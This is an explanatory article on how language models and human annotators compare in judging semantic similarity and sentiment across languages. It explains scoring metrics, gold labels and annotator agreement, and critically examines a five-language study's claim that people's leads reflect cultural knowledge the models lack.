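# How language models compare with people in judging similarity and sentiment across languages and cultures

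## Similarity and sentiment tasks and how they are scored

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to process or produce language. Researchers often test them on judging whether two texts mean the same thing and whether a text is positive or negative. Search engines, translation tools and programs that sort customer reviews rely on these judgements. Much of the early testing was in English, but researchers have since extended it to many other languages. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) reported that people scored higher than models on similarity in Arabic and on sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian. They suggested that the models lacked cultural knowledge that more training data alone would not supply. Whether that explanation holds depends a good deal on what the tests measure and who decided the right answers.

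An example in Galician, a language of north-western Spain, shows the difficulty of judging similarity. *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) includes a sentence about the two competitors who had dominated the 2017 Galicia Cup and who came back to the regional competition *pola porta grande*, literally "through the big door". If this is paired with a sentence saying that they came back in triumph, a Galician will probably call the two equivalent. Someone who learned the language from a textbook knows *porta* and *grande* but may not know the idiom, and so may think that only the second sentence is about winning.

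The sentiment readers see in a comment can depend on their dialect. The Arabic word *afiah* means health in the Gulf, Egyptian, Iraqi and Levantine dialects but fire in Moroccan Arabic, according to *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020). An online comment wishing someone *afiah* is therefore kind to an Egyptian reader but could seem like a curse to a Moroccan one. *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (2022) measured a similar effect with sarcasm, which Arabic speakers labelled better in their own dialect, or in one they knew well, than in dialects they did not know.

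### The tasks and their gold labels

Semantic textual similarity is the task of rating how nearly two texts mean the same thing. The usual scale runs from 0 to 5. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, describe the version they used for SemEval, a long-running series of contests in language processing. Each step has its own example:

| Score | How the sentences compare | Example |
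|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Same apart from minor details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly the same, but something important differs or is missing | John says people see him as a witness and not a suspect; John says he is no longer a suspect |
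| 2 | Different, with some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Different, on the same topic | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys hearing the guitar |
| 0 | Nothing in common | A dog runs through snow; a racing driver drives through mud |

The choice between a 3 and a 4 depends on whether a missing detail is important, which raters judge for themselves. Cer and colleagues did this deliberately. They wanted a scale that people without training in linguistics could use, and they expected the ratings to reflect knowledge of the world as well as the meanings of words.

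Semantic relatedness is looser than similarity because it counts anything two texts have in common, such as topic. "Night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar. *SemRel2024* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024) gives the pair "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon", which should score low for similarity and high for relatedness. *MUSTS* (Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2025) points to Polish and Finnish datasets that circulate as similarity tests although their annotators judged relatedness. A model that gives the sentence pair about the cold a low score would be right on a similarity dataset and wrong on a relatedness dataset, so a model judging similarity may do poorly in Polish partly because the annotators judged relatedness.

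Sentiment classification assigns a text to a class such as positive, negative or neutral. Emotion classification assigns it to one or more emotions, such as anger or joy. The list of emotions varies. El Assadi and colleagues used a dataset with six, while *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used fourteen, including awe, relief and sympathy.

A gold label is the answer that a dataset treats as correct. Gold labels usually start with human annotators, but how they reach the dataset varies. In the 2017 contest, five crowd workers rated most of the English pairs, and the organisers averaged their ratings. For most of the Arabic, Spanish and Turkish material, translators worked on each English sentence without considering the one it was paired with, and the organisers reused the English scores. Nobody had rated the Arabic pairs in Arabic. If translation made the sentences in a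 pair less similar, an Arabic reader who notices will score lower. Ranasinghe and colleagues are also concerned about commonly used German and Russian similarity sets, which were machine-translated from English and not corrected by a human editor.

Other projects collect judgments from speakers of each language. Ousidhoum and colleagues gathered sentences in 13 languages, including news in Hausa and YouTube comments in Algerian Arabic, and had native speakers judge them by best-worst scaling. Each annotator picks the most related and least related from a few sentence pairs, and combining many such choices gives every pair a score between 0 and 1. To check the scores, the team split the annotations into halves, scored the pairs from each half separately and correlated the results. The correlation ranged from 0.64 in Algerian Arabic to 0.96 in the Marathi and Telugu test sets, so the gold labels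 are more reliable in some languages than in others. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) also used native speakers, but to judge pairs of single words, with at least ten people rating each pair without seeing the English originals.

Dai and colleagues translated short scenarios into seven languages and asked at least five native speakers of each language what emotion each scenario would arouse. The majority answer became the gold label, and if there was no majority, they added two more annotators. The same scenario can therefore have different correct answers in Japanese and Swahili, which would be impossible if the English labels were copied to the other languages.

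### How an embedding model gets its score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, the tester computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it leaves only their directions to affect the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

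A cosine of 0.96 does not translate into any particular rating between 0 and 5. Testers get round this by comparing orderings. They rank the sentence pairs by gold label, rank them again by cosine, and compute the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly and -1 when one reverses the other. If no two pairs tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here is a case with four pairs:

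| Pair | Gold label | Cosine | Gold rank | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.88 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The score is below 1 because the model swapped B and C. The model also gave 0.80 to D, a pair of sentences with nothing in common. That looks like a worse mistake, but it doesn't lower ρ because D still ranks last.

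The Pearson correlation, which takes account of the distances between scores, would be about 0.90 on these numbers. Cer and colleagues ranked the 2017 contestants by Pearson. Five years later, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues chose Spearman, citing evidence that Pearson is a poor guide to performance on similarity tasks. Scores from the two periods are therefore not directly comparable. Many papers multiply the correlation by 100, so 0.8 appears as 80.

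The main similarity measure in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is Spearman correlation based on cosine similarity. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues launched the benchmark in *MTEB* (2022) with 58 datasets covering 112 languages, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it as the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models. The current English edition has 41 datasets in seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). Similarity is only one of the seven, so a high overall average is weak evidence of how well a model handles similarity.

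For sentiment a cosine is not enough, because the answer has to be a label. MTEB handles this in three steps:

1. The embedding model turns every text in a training set and a test set into a vector.
2. A small classifier, a logistic regression, learns from the training vectors and their gold labels, in at most 100 rounds of adjustment. It gives each position in the vector a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability for each class.
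3. The classifier labels the test vectors. Its main score is accuracy, the share of labels that match the gold labels.

The embedding model stays fixed, and the test measures whether a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, can recover sentiment from the model's vectors. This training can give the classifier an advantage over people who take the test with only the instructions. If the original annotators tended to mark dull press releases as positive, the classifier can learn that habit, while a person has no way of knowing about it.

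### How a generative model gets its score

Because a generative model writes text, a tester can ask it for a judgment directly. Ranasinghe and colleagues gave their models two sentences and asked for their semantic textual similarity as a number from 0.0 to 5.0, with no explanation. They had first asked only for "similarity", but early experiments suggested that some models rated grammatical similarity instead. They also tried prompts with five rated examples in English, with five in the language of the test, and with six that spelled out the reasoning. The model's number replaces the cosine, and the tester calculates the Spearman correlation as before. For sentiment, the model names a class, and the tester counts how often it matches the gold label.

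El Assadi and colleagues gave generative models the same instructions as their human annotators. This is closer to the human situation than the embedding protocol, because neither the person nor the generative model uses a classifier fitted to the dataset's labels. However, a generative model's score depends on how the prompt is worded, so it reflects both the model and the prompt.

### Agreement and the human baseline

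Inter-annotator agreement is how far people who label the same items independently give the same answers. For ratings, researchers can use the Spearman correlation between two annotators. For classes, the plain percentage of matching labels is misleading, because two people who labelled at random would still match some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the annotators' observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the English sentiment test of El Assadi and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 25 of the 40 items, or 62.5%. Suppose that between them they chose one class 56% of the time and the other 44%. Two labels drawn at random from that mixture match with probability 0.56² + 0.44², or about 0.507, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 20 of the 40 items. Kappa is then (0.625 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507) = 0.24,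 which is the published figure.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most texts, if one class dominates. Two annotators who each call 90% of texts neutral would match on 82% by chance. If they match on 85%, kappa is only 0.17.

A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the models, marked against the same gold labels. Agreement between annotators does not by itself provide this baseline. El Assadi and colleagues note that earlier similarity datasets reported how well annotators agreed but did not convert this into a score comparable with a model's.

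A model can score above the human baseline without understanding the texts any better than people do, so the baseline is not a ceiling. Suppose an item has two possible labels, and each annotator independently picks the more common reading four times in five. If the gold label is the majority vote of five such annotators, it will match the common reading about 94% of the time. A sixth person, exactly as good as the other five, will match the gold label on about 77% of items, while a model that has learned always to give the common reading will match it on 94%. The sixth person scores lower because the majority vote averages out individual differences that remain in one person's answers. El Assadi and colleagues therefore treat the baseline as a diagnostic tool for finding both tests with noisy labels and tests where models fall short. The baseline also depends on who takes the test. A Moroccan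 and an Egyptian would set different baselines for comments that mention *afiah*.

### Classes of language resources

Models learn from text, and far more of it is available in some languages than in others. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used to estimate the amount of unlabelled text.

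| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Greenlandic, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

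Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but few labelled datasets, whereas class 0 languages have almost none of either. The counts are from 2020, but researchers still use the scheme, as *Structural Silence* (2026) does in discussing Bengali. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, but there is no fixed cut-off. Ranasinghe and colleagues count every language below class 4 as low-resource.

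El Assadi and colleagues place English and Arabic in class 5, Russian in class 4, Danish in class 3 and Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, in class 1. Arabic's place in class 5 is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which models do badly wherever text is scarce. But a single class for Arabic hides differences between its varieties. Ousidhoum and colleagues had particular trouble finding suitable text in Algerian Arabic, which they list with Hausa and Kinyarwanda among the low-resource languages.

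### What "gap" can mean

Researchers use the word "gap" for three different comparisons, and a gap in one does not imply a gap in the others. One compares a person with a model on the same items in a single language. For example, on Arabic similarity, El Assadi and colleagues measured Spearman correlations (multiplied by 100) of 67.5 for their annotator and 40.9 for the best of 13 embedding models.

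Another comparison is between one model's scores in two languages. In tests by Ranasinghe and colleagues, SFR-Embedding-2_R, a leading embedding model of late 2024, scored 0.863 in English and 0.334 in Tamil. That comparison does not measure how well people do. The Tamil test has 100 pairs, compared with 1,380 in English, and its sentences may be harder or its labels noisier. If so, Tamil speakers would also score lower, and the gap between them and the model could be much smaller than the model's drop from English to Tamil.

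The word can also refer to a difference between communities of readers, with no model involved. Dai and colleagues give the example of a scene with white lanterns, which East Asian readers tend to connect with funerals and mourning, and which readers elsewhere may find tranquil or even festive. Cultural competence is the ability to read a text as members of a given community would, so a model that answers "contentment" could show it for one community and lack it for another. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who reads the scene as other Spanish speakers do may score badly against Chinese gold labels. If a dataset's labels were copied from English, the answer key leaves out this difference, and a reader who follows the local interpretation gets the item wrong.

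## A comparison of people and models in five languages

MTEB ranks embedding models against one another but includes no human scores, so a developer whose model scores 70 on a similarity dataset cannot tell from the leaderboard whether most people would do better. El Assadi and colleagues collected human scores on 16 of the benchmark's datasets and published the final version of their study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The best model beat the people on most of the tests, and the exceptions were all in languages other than English.

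### Tasks, annotators and models

The 16 datasets cover English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian Bokmål. Twelve are only in English, and the other four are in several languages. Counting each language of a dataset separately gives 26 task-language pairs, of which 16 are English. Arabic and Russian have three pairs each, and Danish and Norwegian have two each.

Similarity and classification work as in the rest of MTEB, with Spearman correlation and accuracy as the scores. The study also includes two tasks that have less to do with sentiment or shades of meaning. In clustering, the annotator sorts 30 texts into groups of his own choosing, and the score measures how well these match the dataset's categories. It combines homogeneity (h), which is high when each group holds texts from a single category, with completeness (c), which is high when all the texts from a category land in the same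 group:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Putting every text in a group of its own would make h equal to 1 but lower c.

In reranking, the annotator gets a search query and a short list of documents and judges which are relevant. The team chose this task as a stand-in for search because nobody could read thousands of documents for every query. The score is mean average precision, which is the mean of each query's average precision. If a ranking puts the two relevant documents first and third, precision is 1 at the first position (one relevant document out of one) and 2/3 at the third (two out of three), so the average precision for that query is 0.83.

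The tests are short because the team preferred many small tests to a few large ones. Each has 20 to 50 items, and in a sentiment test of 40 texts, each text counts for 2.5 points.

Three co-authors of the study did all the labelling. They were men aged 20 to 35 who work in language processing and have native or near-native command of the languages they labelled. Two labelled the English items, and each of the other languages had one annotator. They worked independently and saw neither the gold labels nor the models' answers. Many of the datasets have no public labelling guidelines, so the team wrote instructions from the descriptions in the original papers and tested them on a few items first. El Assadi and colleagues call the annotators average or above-average raters and expect that experts would do better, particularly on technical material.

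The 13 embedding models range from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with about 22 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to e5-mistral-7b-instruct, with about 7 billion. Some are multilingual and others are mainly for English. The team ran them on the same items that the people had labelled.

One of the two multilingual datasets that matter most for the cultural explanation comes from *SemEval-2022 Task 8* (2022), a contest on comparing news stories. The dataset supplies similarity items in Arabic, Russian and English. The organisers collected nearly 10,000 pairs of articles in 18 language combinations and had annotators rate them on seven dimensions of similarity. Articles are harder to compare than the short sentences in older similarity tests. Two articles may share much of their wording yet describe events years apart. The best entry reached a correlation of 0.818 with the gold labels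 across languages, and the organisers found that human annotators could do better.

The other dataset supplies sentiment items in Arabic, Russian, Norwegian and English. It comes from *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Persian* (Mollanorozy, Tanti and Nissim, 2023), which gathered existing sentiment datasets for 31 languages to test which languages benefit when a model learns from Persian. Because the collection combines separate datasets, the Arabic texts may differ from the English ones in subject or difficulty.

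### Results outside English

Over all 26 pairs, people averaged 77.6, ranking fourth of 14. The best model, jasper_en_vision_language_v1, averaged 80.1. Two models of about 7 billion parameters, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, also scored slightly higher than people. The weakest model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, averaged 61.9.

These averages mix four different measures and lean heavily towards English. On the 16 English pairs, jasper averaged 88.6 and people 77.0. On the ten non-English pairs, people averaged 78.7 and jasper only 66.7. The "en" in jasper's name stands for English, so its lower average there is perhaps unsurprising. The best single model on those ten pairs was e5-mistral-7b-instruct, at 69.3. People were therefore well ahead of any single model outside English, although about half of that lead comes from Arabic similarity. Without it, people average 79.9 and e5-mistral-7b-instruct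 75.2.

| Test | People | Best model | People's lead | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic similarity | 67.5 | 40.9 | +26.6 | jasper_en_vision_language_v1 |
| Arabic sentiment | 95.0 | 77.5 | +17.5 | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
| Russian sentiment | 92.5 | 81.2 | +11.3 | multilingual-e5-small |
| Norwegian sentiment | 85.0 | 75.0 | +10.0 | multilingual-e5-large |
| Norwegian reranking | 89.8 | 92.2 | −2.4 | multilingual-e5-large |
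| Arabic clustering | 76.0 | 78.8 | −2.8 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Danish reranking | 91.4 | 95.0 | −3.6 | multilingual-e5-large |
| Russian clustering | 68.0 | 77.7 | −9.7 | e5-mistral-7b-instruct |
| Russian similarity | 58.7 | 69.5 | −10.8 | jasper_en_vision_language_v1 |
| Danish clustering | 62.7 | 76.0 | −13.3 | e5-mistral-7b-instruct |

The comparison favors the models, because "best model" means whichever of the 13 scored highest on each test. A user who always picked the best model in advance would average 76.4 across the ten tests, slightly below the people. Without Arabic similarity, the user would average 80.3, slightly above the people's 79.9.

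Arabic similarity was unusual in that all 13 models did badly, scoring from 6.2 to 40.9, and the two largest were among the worst. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and e5-mistral-7b-instruct scored 15.3 and 16.0, while multilingual-e5-small, which has 118 million parameters, scored 28.8. On news articles from the same contest, the best model reached 69.5 in Russian and 82.9 in English, so a general inability of embedding models to compare news stories cannot alone explain the low Arabic scores.

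On sentiment, the annotators matched the gold label on 38 of 40 texts in Arabic, 37 in Russian and 34 in Norwegian. On English texts from the same collection, people scored 77.5 and the best model 95.5. In Arabic, the person scored 95.0 and the model 77.5, so the model's 18-point lead in English became a 17.5-point lead for the person. About half of this 35.5-point change comes from the higher human score, which a lack of cultural knowledge in models can't explain. The Arabic texts may have been easier for a person to classify, their labels may have been more accurate, or the Arabic annotator may have been more careful.

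El Assadi and colleagues write that the human advantage is strongest on non-English tasks, where people beat the best model 29% of the time, compared with 0% on English-only tasks. The 29% is 4 wins out of 14, but the 14 are all the pairs from the four multilingual datasets, including four English tests that people lost. On the ten non-English pairs alone, people won four, or 40%. They won two out of three in Arabic, one out of three in Russian, one out of two in Norwegian and none out of two in Danish. With so few pairs, one different result would change any of these percentages a great deal.

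People do much better against the average model. They beat the average of the 13 models on all ten non-English pairs but on only 6 of the 16 English ones, partly because the English-focused models pull the average down. In Arabic sentiment, for example, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 53.5, against 77.0 for multilingual-e5-large. Someone choosing a model for Arabic would have little reason to consider all-mpnet-base-v2, so an average that includes it is rather easy to beat.

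### English results and annotator agreement

The best model outscored people on every English test, by margins from less than one point to more than 35. English is the only language with two annotators, so the study can measure agreement only there. It uses kappa (κ) for classification, the Spearman correlation between the two annotators (ρ) for similarity and reranking, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) for clustering. The ARI measures how often two people agree on whether a pair of texts belongs together and, like kappa, corrects for chance.

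| English test | People | Best model | Model's lead | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, research papers | 49.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 | ARI 0.00 |
| Clustering, Reddit discussions | 68.8 | 100.0 | 31.2 | ARI 0.42 |
| Emotion | 45.8 | 75.4 | 29.6 | κ 0.39 |
| Clustering, sentences by topic | 54.0 | 83.3 | 29.3 | ARI 0.15 |
| Sentiment, multilingual collection | 77.5 | 95.5 | 18.0 | κ 0.24 |
| Reranking, Core17 | 85.2 | 98.8 | 13.6 | ρ 0.80 |
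| Toxic comments | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.4 | κ 0.55 |
| Similarity, SICK-R | 82.7 | 94.1 | 11.4 | ρ 0.63 |
| Similarity, STSBenchmark | 80.4 | 90.9 | 10.5 | ρ 0.58 |
| Reranking, Robust04 | 88.5 | 98.8 | 10.3 | ρ 0.75 |
| Reranking, Wikipedia | 82.4 | 90.6 | 8.2 | ρ 0.64 |
| Reranking, News21 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 7.3 | ρ 0.85 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 84.4 | 90.9 | 6.5 | κ 0.41 |
| Similarity, news articles | 78.4 | 82.9 | 4.5 | ρ 0.75 |
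| Clustering, cities | 97.6 | 100.0 | 2.4 | ARI 0.91 |
| Similarity, STS12 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 0.8 | ρ 0.77 |

The models' biggest leads tend to be on the tests where the annotators agreed least. In a conference slide, El Assadi and colleagues report a strong correlation of −0.82 between annotator agreement and the model's lead. They take this as a sign that models do well on such tests by reproducing the habits of whoever labelled the data.

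Emotion classification is their main example. The two annotators chose the same emotion for 25 of the 48 texts. One text, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", has the gold label fear, though surprise seems at least as good an answer. Another writer feels cheated because she or he supports the family while someone else spends hours a day gaming. The gold label for that is joy. A person who reads the text properly will get it wrong. If the mislabelling follows a pattern, the classifier fitted to a model's vectors can learn it. The team therefore doubts that the best model's score of 75.4, against 45.8 for people, reflects a better understanding of emotion. (Parts of the paper give the model's score as 87.1, but that is jasper's average over four English classification tests.)

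Some of the −0.82 correlation between disagreement and human scores follows from how the scores are calculated. When two people give a text different labels, at least one of them misses the gold label. The emotion annotators differed on 23 texts, so at least 23 of their 96 answers were wrong, and their average could not have exceeded 76%. The best model came very close to that limit. This supports the team's point that a model's lead on such a test is weak evidence of understanding, but it also makes the correlation less surprising than it looks.

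The correlation also combines three measures of agreement that are not on a common scale, and four kinds of task that differ in other ways. The pattern is clear within clustering. The model led by 2.4 points on cities, where the annotators nearly always agreed, and by around 30 points on the other three tests. The pattern also holds fairly well for similarity, but it disappears in reranking, where the model's largest lead was on Core17, the test with the second-highest agreement.

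El Assadi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish agreement figures alongside model scores, and that developers repair or drop datasets where kappa is below 0.4 or the correlation between annotators is below 0.6. The English part of the multilingual sentiment collection has a kappa of 0.24, well below the recommended minimum for kappa. Three of the four human wins come from the Arabic, Russian and Norwegian parts of the same collection. Each of those parts had only one annotator, so it is impossible to check whether two speakers of the same language would have agreed more than the two English annotators did.

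### The cultural explanation

El Assadi and colleagues first write that people probably lead in Arabic, Russian and Norwegian because they know things about culture and context that the models miss, particularly where a language has fewer resources. They are firmer when they advise developers, writing that the gaps reveal limitations "that scaling training data alone cannot address" and that closing them requires new model designs or training methods.

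The experiment does not test either claim directly. Researchers could test the first by separating items that need cultural knowledge from items that do not and checking whether people's advantage is concentrated in the former, but the team reports only a single score for each test. To test the second, researchers would need models that differ in how much Arabic or Norwegian text they were trained on but are otherwise alike, but the 13 models differ in size, design and training all at once. The team acknowledges that the study "does not fully explain why these gaps arise". It lists gaps in training data, biases in subject matter or culture, and variation within languages as possible causes, and notes that developers often don't disclose their training data.

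The first of those possible causes is hard to reconcile with the advice to developers. If a model does badly on Arabic news because it has seen too little of it, more Arabic news might well help. The team also uses the quantity of data to explain other results, attributing the models' strength in English to the language's dominance in training data and suggesting that people did not outperform the models in any Danish comparison because models have good coverage of Germanic languages.

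The choice of tests probably explains the Danish result. Danish had only clustering and reranking tests, and people lost at both tasks in every language. Norwegian is closely related to Danish, and on reranking, the only task the two languages share, people trailed the best model by similar amounts, 2.4 points in Norwegian and 3.6 in Danish. The win rates differ because Norwegian also had a sentiment test, and people did better on sentiment.

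El Assadi and colleagues contrast the models' advantage in technical tasks with people's advantage in tasks that draw on culture. This fits the non-English results fairly well, since people did better on all three sentiment tests and one of the two similarity tests. But English sentiment and emotion also draw on culture, and models did much better than people on both. Noisy labels may explain this, as the team argues for emotion. Alternatively, models may have learned the culture of English speakers from their vast English training text. That would support the idea that culture matters but contradict the claim that more text cannot supply it.

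The leads also do not grow as a language's resources shrink. The two largest are in Arabic, a class 5 language, and the smallest of the four is in Norwegian Bokmål, a class 1 language. The team considers only the two Arabic leads statistically significant. All nine generative models it tested came closer to the Arabic annotator on sentiment than any embedding model did.

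## What the five-language comparison does and does not show

El Assadi and colleagues attribute people's leads over models in Arabic, Russian and Norwegian to cultural knowledge that the models lack. But their appendices and the source datasets suggest other possible causes. Embedding models may be the wrong type of model for these tests, the tests are short, and some of the texts and labels are faulty. The question that people answered when rating the Arabic news articles also depends little on culture.

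### Generative models on the same texts

In all four cases where people led, they led over embedding models. The team also tested nine generative models, all released in 2025, on the same items: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, each in a full and a mini version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small, and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The English rows in the table come from the same two collections as the other rows.

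| Test | People | Best embedding model | GPT-5 | Best of nine generative models | Worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic sentiment | 95.0 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 (GPT-5 mini) | 85.5 |
| Norwegian sentiment | 85.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 (GPT-5) | 77.2 |
| Russian sentiment | 92.5 | 81.2 | 87.5 | 92.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 64.0 |
| English sentiment | 77.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) | 93.0 |
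| Arabic similarity | 67.5 | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.1 (GPT-5) | 35.3 |
| Russian similarity | 58.7 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 78.6 (Mistral Small) | 51.3 |
| English news similarity | 78.4 | 82.9 | 67.8 | 81.6 (GPT-4.1) | 67.8 |

On sentiment, the best generative model equalled the human annotator in Arabic and Russian and beat the one in Norwegian. Picking the best of nine models after seeing the results favours the models. But GPT-5 alone matched the gold label on 109 of 120 texts across the three languages (37 in Arabic, 37 in Norwegian and 35 in Russian), the same as the three annotators' combined total.

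GPT-5 did not fall behind native or near-native readers, which suggests that these texts did not call for cultural knowledge that a model could not get from text. However, OpenAI trains its models on people's feedback on their answers as well as on text. The sentiment texts had also been public for years before 2025, so a model may have seen some of them in training, along with their labels.

Nor does every generative model do well. In Russian, five of the nine scored below the best embedding model.

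The English emotion results help explain why the embedding models lost on sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian. People scored 45.8 on English emotion, and the best of the nine generative models scored 43.1. The best embedding model scored 75.4, using a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels. This supports the team's suspicion that the high score reflects labelling habits. The embedding models had the same kind of help on the three sentiment tasks, so the most likely reason they lost is that their vectors do not hold the sentiment of these texts in a form that a simple classifier can use.

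The better type of model can also differ between tasks in the same language. All nine generative models beat every embedding model on Norwegian sentiment, but on Norwegian reranking the best generative model scored 79.6, compared with 89.8 for the person and 92.2 for the best embedding model. A model's score in Norwegian therefore depends heavily on how well its type suits the task, regardless of what it has learned about Norway.

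On Arabic similarity, the generative models narrowed the gap but did not close it. GPT-5 cut the person's lead from 26.6 points to 10.4, and eight of the nine generative models beat the best embedding model. GPT-5 was also 10.6 points behind people on the English news pairs, so its shortfall is not specific to Arabic. GPT-4.1 fits the cultural explanation better because it was slightly ahead of people in English and about 11 points behind in Arabic. In Russian, eight of the nine models beat the person.

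### Thirty pairs and one reader

The human lead of 26.6 points on Arabic similarity is the largest in the study, but it comes from one person's ratings of 30 pairs of articles. El Assadi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7 to 83.3 for his score. They count a model as significantly different if its score lies outside that interval, and the best embedding model scored 40.9, which is only 0.8 points below it.

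This test treats the model's score as exact, although it comes from the same 30 pairs and is just as uncertain. A standard way to compare two correlations is to apply Fisher's transformation to each, which makes their errors roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

After transformation, the person's 0.675 becomes 0.82 and the model's 0.409 becomes 0.43, a difference of 0.39. Each transformed value has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. For 30 pairs that is 0.19, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/27), or about 0.27. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the person and the model were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time.

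That calculation treats the two scores as independent, but the person and the model rated the same pairs. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the difference between their scores is more reliable than the calculation suggests. Williams's test accounts for this dependence. Singh, Li and colleagues (2022) used it in *GateNLP-UShef at SemEval-2022 Task 8* to compare versions of their own system for rating news stories.

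The test also requires the correlation between the person's ratings and the model's. With scores of 0.675 and 0.409 on 30 pairs, the lead would be significant only if that correlation were about 0.6 or higher. If the two sets of ratings had nothing in common beyond their agreement with the gold labels, it would be about 0.675 × 0.409, or 0.28. I would guess that the lead is not significant, but the team has released its data, so anyone could run the test.

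The 40.9 is the highest of 13 model scores, so using it for the comparison favours the models. Against the median model's 28.8, the person's lead rises to 1.9 standard errors. All 13 models scored below the person, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unlucky choice of 30 pairs would affect every model.

The person's lead on Arabic sentiment is more secure. The person matched 38 of the 40 gold labels, and the best embedding model's score is equivalent to matching 31. A paired test counts only the texts that one got right and the other got wrong. If the model missed both texts that the person missed, the count is 7 to 0 in the person's favor, and the probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 0.016. If the model got both right, the count is 9 to 2, and the probability is 0.065.

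In Norwegian and Russian, the best embedding model was only four or five texts behind the person, and its score was inside the person's interval (70.9 to 92.9 in Norwegian, 80.1 to 97.4 in Russian). These intervals account for chance variation in which texts were sampled, but not for variation between readers.

### What the raters of the Arabic news judged

The Arabic similarity items are pairs of news articles from the first half of 2020. They come from a contest, *SemEval-2022 Task 8*, whose organisers trained 25 annotators to compare articles on a four-point scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". The annotators answered seven questions about each pair, covering places, people and organisations, time, narrative, style, tone and overall similarity.

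Only the overall rating became the gold label. For that rating, annotators judged whether two articles cover "the same substantive news story" and were told to ignore style, framing and tone. Two reports that New York City was testing two more people for coronavirus count as very similar. Two other reports count as somewhat dissimilar, even though both involve India and the same research council. One is about a plan to test everyone with flu symptoms in Chandigarh, and the other is about a study of how the virus was spreading in India.

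Cultural differences in reading would probably matter most for tone, which the gold label leaves out. The annotators also agreed less about tone. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.77 for the overall question and 0.38 for tone. Part of that difference arises because annotators rated most pairs very similar in tone, and alpha can be low when one answer dominates, even if annotators mostly agree. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was 0.76 for the overall question and 0.67 for tone.

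The overall ratings correlated closely with the narrative ratings (0.88) and fairly closely with the ratings for people and organisations (0.79). An Arabic reader who knows the region's politicians and parties would have an advantage in rating people and organisations, but a model can learn facts such as who holds which office from more Arabic news.

The annotator in the five-language comparison may have been answering a different question from the original raters. The original raters had a detailed codebook, 30 practice pairs with explanations, another 30 pairs for calibration and a meeting every two weeks, whereas the annotator had a scale from 0 to 5 and instructions that El Assadi and colleagues wrote from published descriptions.

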